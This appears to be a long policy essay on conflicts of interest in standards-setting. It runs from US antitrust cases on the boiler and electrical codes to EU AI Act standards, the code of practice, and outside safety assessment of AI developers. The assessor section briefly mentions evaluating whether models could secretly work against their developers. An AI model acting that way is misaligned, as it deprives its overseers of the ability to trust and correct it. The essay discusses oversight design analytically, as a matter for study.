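*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a US Supreme Court judgment, describes what happened next. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chair, T. R. Hardin, an executive at an insurance company whose controlling shareholder bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's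 staff passed it to Hardin, who answered the letter he had helped to write. He treated his answer as "unofficial" so that he would not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

Hardin wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This did not follow, because fitting the device slightly higher could allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. After Hydrolevel complained, the main committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device. ASME later held an internal inquiry and cleared all its officials. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate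 subcommittee in 1975.

Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court ordered it to pay about $7.5 million, which an appeals court found excessive.

The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that ASME had lent Hardin its reputation "without any meaningful safeguards" and was in the best position to prevent abuses. It added that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for misconduct. Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that ASME had gained nothing from the fraud. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one dishonest answer had exposed it to damages that might cripple it.

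The code already existed when Hardin wrote his answer, and he was adjudicating whether one company's product complied with it. A more balanced subcommittee would not have helped Hydrolevel, because the chair could answer alone. Hardin should have recused himself, and someone without a stake should have checked the reply. In response to the lawsuit, ASME began publishing technical inquiries with its answers and corrected a few answers in the process. Publication lets a rival spot a slanted answer, but only after it has gone out.

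An AI standards committee would get similar questions. A developer might ask whether a requirement for human oversight allows a competitor's automated monitor. Employees of either company could explain how the monitor works but should not help decide the answer.

### A meeting full of steel salesmen

The National Fire Protection Association had more than 31,500 members, including companies, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials. Every three years it revised the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopted as law with little or no change. The code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, wanted it to permit plastic conduit too.

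Carlon said plastic was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. Steel producers said it might give off toxic fumes in a fire, a concern that had some scientific basis. An expert panel first rejected Carlon's proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. The proposal then went to the association's annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

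According to *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), another Supreme Court judgment, the steel companies won by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. Plastic would have won if five of the 230 recruits had stayed at home.

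The association's board rejected Carlon's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury agreed that they had broken no rules, and found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

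Allied argued that it was immune from antitrust liability. Antitrust law lets American companies lobby the government for laws that hurt their competitors, and Allied said that influencing the association was much the same because governments routinely wrote its code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association any authority and many of the people who decided what went into the code had a financial interest in the result. Justice White, dissenting, warned that people who write safety codes would now face antitrust suits.

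The majority ruled narrowly and did not set out general rules of liability. Companies could present accurate scientific evidence to a standards body and argue for it vigorously, but they risked liability if they stacked the body with voters who shared their financial interest. Following the association's rules was no defence if those rules did too little to prevent bias. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

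Unlike Hardin, the voters at this meeting were setting a standard. Recusing everyone with a stake would have made no sense, since makers of steel and plastic, builders and insurers all had one. The association needed a rule on composition instead, and it had one for its expert panels. No single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats, according to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the appeals court judgment in the same case. The panel approved plastic, but the meeting, which had no such cap, overturned its decision. A cap on an AI working group would be just as easy to defeat if an uncapped general meeting had the final vote.

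The Supreme Court's reasoning fits awkwardly with the idea that writing a standard is a bargain. The Court wrote that the law lets competitors set standards only on the understanding that they will do so in a "nonpartisan manner", and Fuller's farmer has no such duty when trading onions. The farmer's trade binds only the two people who make it, while the electrical code affected builders and tenants who had no vote at the meeting. Companies on a standards committee can still argue for what suits them, but the law has more reason to limit their power to decide, because some of the burden will fall on other people.

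### A third of fifteen seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organisations that write American National Standards. Under the 2025 edition of its rules (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, but no company, individual or interest category (a group such as producers, users or testing laboratories) may dominate. ANSI (2026) warned the organisations that they might lose their accreditation if they did not confirm by 9 March that they complied with this edition.

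According to the rules, a committee has historically been balanced if no category has more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. But ANSI can approve a different formula. An organisation whose committee fails the test must look for members from other groups, but the balance rule does not require it to stop work in the meantime. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

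Suppose a committee of 15 is writing a safety standard for AI systems that set drug doses. Developers, cloud computing providers and consultants all want seats. If the organisers group them all as "industry", they can have at most five seats in total. If the organisers treat each as a separate category, each can have five seats, and together they could fill the committee.

ANSI's example of an acceptable voting rule requires a majority of members to take part and two-thirds of those voting to approve. If all 15 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes to pass. The table assumes that the three groups fill every seat the cap allows and vote together.

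| | Counted as one category | Counted as three |
|---|---|---|
| Seats they can hold | 5 | 15 |
| Votes they need from other members to pass a proposal | 5 | 0 |
| Votes they need from other members to block one | 1 | 0 |

ANSI also requires organisers to seek out users, so a committee with no hospitals would be hard to defend. But four developers, three cloud providers and three consultants could together pass any proposal, with every category still under the cap. If the organisers decided that the standard was not "safety-related", a single industry category could hold seven seats, enough to block any proposal by itself.

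Standards organisations categorise participants differently. An ANSI notice for standards on nuclear reactors in space lists designers, manufacturers and consultants separately, while another about repairing medical devices has one category called "Industry".

ANSI forbids organisers to create categories to avoid the balance requirements, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that purpose. It would be easier to ask whether the groups gain from the same outcome, as the European Court did with the landlords' and tenants' assessors in Langborger's case. A cloud provider might welcome a requirement for more testing, because developers would have to buy more computing from it. The two groups have different interests on that question, so separate categories are fair. But a cloud provider that owns a large stake in a developer belongs with the developers on most questions.

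Consultants are the easiest members to misclassify. ANSI normally classifies them by the interests of their employer or sponsor, and a sponsor is an organisation that pays specifically for the member's work on the committee. A consultant whom a developer pays for committee work should therefore count as a developer, but one who earns most of their income from that developer and pays their own meeting expenses might still pass as independent. Members must disclose funding from other bodies so that the organisers can decide whether it changes their category.

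### When the government lends its power

A committee's decisions matter more when a government enforces them. American states enforce the boiler code, and the EU intends to enforce the work of the European committee on AI standards, though less directly. American courts have been strictest where a government let market participants use its power themselves.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members, and state law reserved six seats for practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 2000s, non-dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, in which the board's hygienist and consumer member took no part. From 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often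 warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but the businesses stopped offering the service anyway.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against North Carolina's dental board. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was immune. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the board was not immune. A board controlled by active market participants is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be an active market participant. The mere possibility of review is not enough. North Carolina had a commission that reviewed the board's formal rules, but the board avoided that review by sending letters instead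 of issuing a rule.

The Court stressed that it was judging the risk created by the board's makeup, not the dentists' good faith. In *Gibson v. Berryhill*, it had disqualified a board of Alabama optometrists from trying its members' competitors because of similar worries. The dental ruling is less restrictive because it lets states keep boards run by the profession, as long as a neutral official takes real responsibility for what the boards do to competitors.

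The Amtrak litigation concerned general rules. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, runs trains on tracks owned by freight companies. According to Justia's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015), Congress in 2008 gave Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration joint authority to issue standards on matters such as punctuality and delays caused by freight railways. The freight companies sued. An appeals court ruled that Amtrak was a private corporation and so could not hold regulatory power, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose.

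The freight companies then argued that even a government body should not make rules for its competitors when it has money at stake. The D.C. Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed and held that the law violated due process by "authorizing an economically self-interested actor to regulate its competitors".

Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018) reports that the D.C. Circuit struck out only the 2008 law's arbitration provision. If Amtrak and the Railroad Administration disagreed, that provision had let Amtrak take its preferred standards to an arbitrator, who could impose them over the agency's objection. Amtrak could still help write the standards, but none could take effect without a neutral agency's approval.

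A government could similarly let AI developers propose testing requirements, or even hold most of the seats on the committee that drafts them, as long as an independent regulator had to approve the result. This safeguard is weak if the regulator cannot evaluate the requirements. Allied told the Supreme Court that state and local governments relied heavily on the electrical code because they lacked the expertise to second-guess it. If a regulator copied an AI committee's threshold into law because nobody on its staff could check it, that would be the kind of nominal approval the Court rejected in the dental case.

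### Seats and staff time

A cap limits seats, but much of a committee's work happens between votes. Someone has to write the first draft, run the tests, answer hundreds of comments and attend subgroup meetings during working hours. A large developer can pay several people to do this full-time, while a patients' group may send one volunteer who has little time to prepare.

The court records contain some evidence that sustained work on standards committees benefits a company. In 1973, after the Hydrolevel affair, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended in a memo that the company keep James on. The executive credited him with getting the bodies that write codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", called this "a planned strategy" and cited the company's market share of more than 70 per cent as proof of its success. The memo shows that at least one market leader treated committee work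 as an investment, though the executive may have exaggerated and the company may have owed its share to good products. James's influence also came from the posts he held, which a cap on seats does not limit.

Allied also persisted after winning the vote, opposing Carlon's request for an interim amendment at every level of the association. The steel companies had been organising since January, while Carlon had planned to send only four people to the annual meeting. Carlon learned about a month before the meeting that opponents could move from the floor to send its proposal back, and by then it was too late to sign up new voters.

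The best evidence that balance rules work comes from the same dispute. Steel producers stood to gain from keeping plastic out of the code, yet they could not stop a panel with a one-third cap from approving it. That was only one vote, however, and the panel had rejected plastic the first time. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often large companies get their way, because a company that quietly shapes a standard by drafting it leaves little to sue over. The Second Circuit cited a 1978 article by Hamilton, who warned that private standards bodies may include too few consumers, workers and small businesses, and may give too little weight to non-economic concerns.

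Low turnout can also undo a cap. In the committee of 15 with five industry members, suppose only eight members return a ballot and one abstains. The ballot is valid under ANSI's example because a majority has taken part. Only seven votes count towards the two-thirds, so the five industry members can pass the standard alone. ANSI requires organisers to give absent members a chance to vote, but that does little to help members who lack time to prepare, such as a nurse who has not been able to read 200 pages.

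ANSI's definition of dominance includes "superior leverage, strength, or representation", so in principle a hospital could complain that one developer had written most of the text. But the hospital would first have to notice, then prepare its case while the developer's staff worked on the next draft. An AI committee could make such complaints easier by recording who proposed each clause and publishing members' sponsors, which ANSI's rules require organisers to disclose only on request. It could also appoint a chair and drafters who are not paid by any developer, and pay hospitals and patients' groups for their time. Limiting developers' hours would be a mistake, because their engineers' work is a large part of the reason for seating them.

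## European AI standards and the code of practice

ANSI's rules limit how many seats each interest group may hold, but in Europe national organisations vote on technical standards, and companies hold many of the seats within those organisations. The EU is using such standards to spell out what its AI Act requires of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. For general-purpose models, it asked independent experts to draft a code of practice instead. Developers helped shape both the standards and the code, but had votes only on the standards.

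### How a standard gets its legal force

The AI Act leaves many details open. For example, it requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk that is. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details in "harmonised standards". Their members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

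The experts write drafts in five working groups, which try to reach consensus. Anyone may then comment on a draft through a national organisation during a public enquiry. After that the national organisations hold a formal vote, and each decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

If the standard passes, the Commission checks it against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the Act it covers. A company may prove compliance some other way, but few are likely to take the trouble. The EU's highest court has ruled that these standards form part of EU law, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out.

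The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21 and does not draft its standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said seven of its officials followed the committee as observers. It had also reviewed every draft in February 2025, so that experts could fix problems before the final check. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after publication.

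### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the committee's secretariat for one and got no answer. It instead searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) covers the 143 people it found.

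| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the JTC 21 members Corporate Europe Observatory identified. The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so it had missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, the true share could have been anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent, depending on who the missing people were. Consultants, at least, have an obvious reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention it online.

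The count is also a better measure of business involvement in general than of AI developers' involvement, because the 54 company employees included people from telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity. At least 15 of the 143, about a tenth, worked for Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon or Google.

A survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, launched in March 2025, seems to contradict the campaigners. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, officials had acknowledged in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

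Both counts could be accurate if many consultants described themselves as independent. If the campaigners had counted the 24 consultants as non-business members, business would have made up only 38 per cent of the people they found. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell which classification is right. They also cannot check the survey results, which are on an internal platform.

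### Seven countries, one line manager

The membership of the national organisations matters more, because these organisations hold the votes. Some publish their membership lists, which makes this evidence better than the LinkedIn search. In France, industry had more than half of the AI committee's seats and civil society had 4 per cent. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. The British committee, which takes part despite Brexit, had 89 members, two of them from civil society.

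A multinational can join the national standards organisation of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together and made similar points, and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Their agreement could look like a consensus among seven countries. A cap on industry seats in each country would not prevent this, since the company needs only one seat in each. To prevent it, JTC 21 would have to count everyone a company employs or pays as a single interest, whichever country they represent.

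Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position its members agreed in their own country, not a personal or company view. But the head still chooses what to emphasise and when to ask awkward questions.

Four organisations receive EU money to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. They may take part in discussions and drafting but may not vote. On average, the Commission gives the consumer body, ANEC, €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. This money covers their work on all standards, not only AI.

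These organisations hold influential posts even though they cannot vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributing to that standard from the beginning. The leader of a working group can have more influence over a clause than a delegate who votes on the finished text. Small businesses are not neutral, though, because some of them also develop AI.

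Staff time is harder to equalise. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

### What the Ombudsman was asked to change

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

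The Commission replied that this last rule would bar every AI provider from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needed. That is a good argument against requiring members to have no conflicts, but a poor one against disclosure, because every company could remain on the committee if the experts' employers and clients were published. On disclosure, the Commission said that someone would first have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. It also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and so are not part of EU law.

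CEN and CENELEC said in an annex to the reply that their rules restrict working documents to the cooperating bodies. They said they had also done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's supervision. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The finding does not establish that the committee is balanced. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that in October the Commission had proposed new transparency requirements and stronger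 duties to include civil society, academics and small firms. Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

### A standard that companies did not get

The clearest test of companies' influence was a dispute over quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. The Microsoft employee who had edited the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert who worked on both the international committee and JTC 21 said that large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard.

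Other members objected that the standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest.

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a quality-management standard for the EU AI Act, in June 2026. The Commission has published the reference to the standard, so providers who follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality-management requirements, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the Act and became applicable on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

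Companies therefore lost the argument over the definition of risk, even though one of their employees was the editor, because the Commission could refuse to give the standard legal force and had staff who understood why it should refuse. But the dispute delayed work on the definition for more than a year. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that late standards were one of the reasons the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies had caused delays on purpose. Nobody has shown this, and the delay also left small companies unsure what to build.

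### Independent chairs and separate workshops

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups writing the code of practice for general-purpose models. It required them to be independent, and most were academics. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities could comment on drafts, but only the chairs and vice-chairs decided what went into the text.

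Developers also met the chairs in dedicated workshops that other participants could not attend. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, made the narrower complaint that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Late access matters because a company that comments last can undo a compromise when nobody else has a chance to respond.

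*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups also alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The requirement that chairs be independent would not cover these consultancies. If a consultancy summarises hundreds of comments for busy chairs, its choices affect which objections they notice.

In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the Ombudsman, saying that the Commission had not responded (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). When the final code appeared in July, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented the developers' involvement as an advantage, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs" (quoted in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

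Separate workshops are reasonable because a developer may be willing to tell the chairs, but not its competitors, how it tests an unreleased model, and the chairs cannot write workable rules without that information. Fuller's objection to private conversations with a judge applies less strongly to someone drafting a general rule, but a written summary of the workshops, with trade secrets removed, would still let the other participants correct false claims about costs.

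### The threat not to sign

The code is voluntary. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but no presumption of conformity, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Those that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a code that most of them rejected would have been of little use and would have embarrassed the Commission.

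The largest developers therefore had bargaining power that no campaigner had. They were still using it a day after the final text came out, when Meta, Google and OpenAI had not said whether they would sign (Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*). Google and OpenAI later signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

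Some changes between drafts of the code favoured the companies. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Industry had criticised the second draft. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

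This sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have decided that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, which its developer can't control. To tell whether the chairs were persuaded or pressured, an outsider would need to compare their reasons for each important change with the comments they received.

The companies did not get everything they wanted, either. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said the final version still imposed "a disproportionate burden" (CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025)). Trade associations say this about most regulation, so the complaint is weak evidence that the chairs resisted pressure from the companies. Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence, because refusing put Meta at a disadvantage.

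### Which design left developers more control

The two processes gave companies different means of influence.

| Means of influence | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Through national organisations, where industry often has most of the seats | None |
| Drafting | Company employees write and edit text | Independent experts wrote the text; developers commented and had separate workshops |
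| Staff time | Years of meetings in several countries at once | Ten months of drafts and meetings |
| Refusal | Weak, because other companies can still use the standard | Strong for the few largest developers |

The standards process probably left companies as a group with more control. They could write the first version, staff the meetings and vote on the result. The evidence is fairly good because it includes published national lists and known editors as well as anonymous interviews. However, it is stronger on companies' opportunity to influence the standards than on their actual influence, and companies lost on the main point in the one dispute with a well-documented outcome.

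The code of practice gave most companies less power than the standards process did, but it gave a few leading developers more. A medium-sized firm that disliked a clause could only comment on it, as a charity could, while a leading developer could also refuse to sign. Most of the evidence that this leverage changed the text comes from campaigners who wanted stricter rules, and testing it would require the companies' private comments.

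Independent chairs are a good protection against developers' influence over votes and drafting, but not against their refusal to sign. The Commission could reduce that threat by making refusal less attractive, for instance by examining non-signatories more closely. A regulator also has more bargaining power if it can write the rules itself when talks fail. For standards, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if a harmonised standard is inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plan to do so.

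### Agreeing on the rule and passing the product

Some critics object to bargaining even over the text. Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC sees some advantage in letting them settle technical details but says that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". People wrongly rejected by a recruitment system have no vote in JTC 21, so they have not consented to any bargain reached there.

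Many people who are content to let developers negotiate a technical standard would still object if a developer's employee voted on whether a particular model met it. Suppose a committee must decide how often a hospital's dosing system may recommend a dangerous dose. The developer proposes one in 10,000 cases and the hospitals propose one in 100,000. A figure in between may be a sensible compromise between cost and safety. But once the standard sets a figure, whether the system exceeds it is a question of fact, so compromise is not a sensible way to settle a dispute between a developer who says it passes and a rival who says it fails.

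A company negotiating a general rule also has some reason for restraint, because a lax limit helps its competitors too and a strict one will bind its own next product. Neither reason applies to a vote on one named system, where the developer wants a pass. Outsiders can also read a bad rule and campaign against it, but they may never see the confidential test results behind a verdict. Hardin's misconduct in the boiler case was in applying the code to one device, not in writing it.

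For general-purpose models, the EU largely separates helping to shape the rules from enforcing them. Developers commented on the code of practice, but the AI Office enforces the AI Act, with advice from a Scientific Panel that excludes developers' employees. For most high-risk systems, however, the provider assesses its own product under the Act and needs no outside approval. Public authorities can investigate afterwards, but the system may already be in use by then.

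Self-assessment makes the wording of the standards more important. If a standard requires "appropriate" testing, the company that helped choose that word will also decide whether its own testing was appropriate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that providers' wide discretion and industry's part in writing standards could together dilute the limits on AI agents. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards addresses part of this danger by requiring reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, an outsider could repeat a company's test and show that the company wrongly passed its own product.

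## Outside safety assessors and people who serve both sides

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own products. In the United States, the largest developers have promised to let outsiders check their safety claims, but so far they have chosen the outsiders themselves. Deciding whether a company's claims are correct is a form of adjudication, but the company is often the assessor's client, and it controls most of the evidence.

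### What the White House Accord left open

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company monitors its most advanced models with internal controls, an internal team confirms that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

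The Accord has no legal force, and none of the four layers has one company inspect another. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The closest provision to this is a further promise to meet regularly and develop common standards and best practices.

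An article in the National Law Review points out that the Accord does not define an independent auditor, set qualifications for one or require anyone to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord, but her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and might gain from stricter rules on who may offer them.

Developers can reasonably attend the standards meetings, since these are negotiations, but nobody else has a seat. Five of the six signatories are best known for building or running large models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells them chips. Under ANSI's usual test, no interest group may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard. Hospitals, insurers and small developers will have no vote on the standards the six companies agree on, even though an outside auditor would naturally measure a company against them.

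### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already promised more than the Accord asks for. After Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and talks with staff.

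OpenAI chose all four. In many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the publication rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses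 to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

These terms are an improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers could not know whether the team had asked for changes, or why.

Apollo is freer to report evidence than to look for it. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Assessors approached by anyone else at OpenAI must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

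The other three have narrower tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers only one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety evaluations and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

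Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

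This is not employee-level access in the ordinary sense. Some limits are reasonable, because a leak of model weights or unreleased research could be dangerous as well as costly. But security doesn't justify letting OpenAI choose which employees the assessors interview. If Boeing could choose which of its engineers the NTSB interviewed, it would control much of the factual record. An approved employee could answer every question truthfully but not know about a problem that a colleague would have mentioned.

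thezvi welcomed the assessments but objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The company still controls the scope of outside reviews, as it could after the Hugging Face attack.

### Employees who talk to assessors

On 9 October, five weeks before it named its assessors, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The company says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

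Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak, talking to METR was part of the job, but OpenAI objected to how Korbak did it. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Balesni believed Altman had already promised in public.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives an invited reviewer more information than the agreement allows. But the dispute could harm later assessments whoever is right, because employees who do not know what they can safely say will probably say less. The three wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

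OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may tell assessors, and by letting someone outside management settle disputes about it. An assessor also needs a way to hear from employees without their managers knowing. The rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking to an unapproved employee makes this harder, because employees with the most awkward information may be the least willing to let the company know they have it.

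### Anthropic's redactions and its consulting partner

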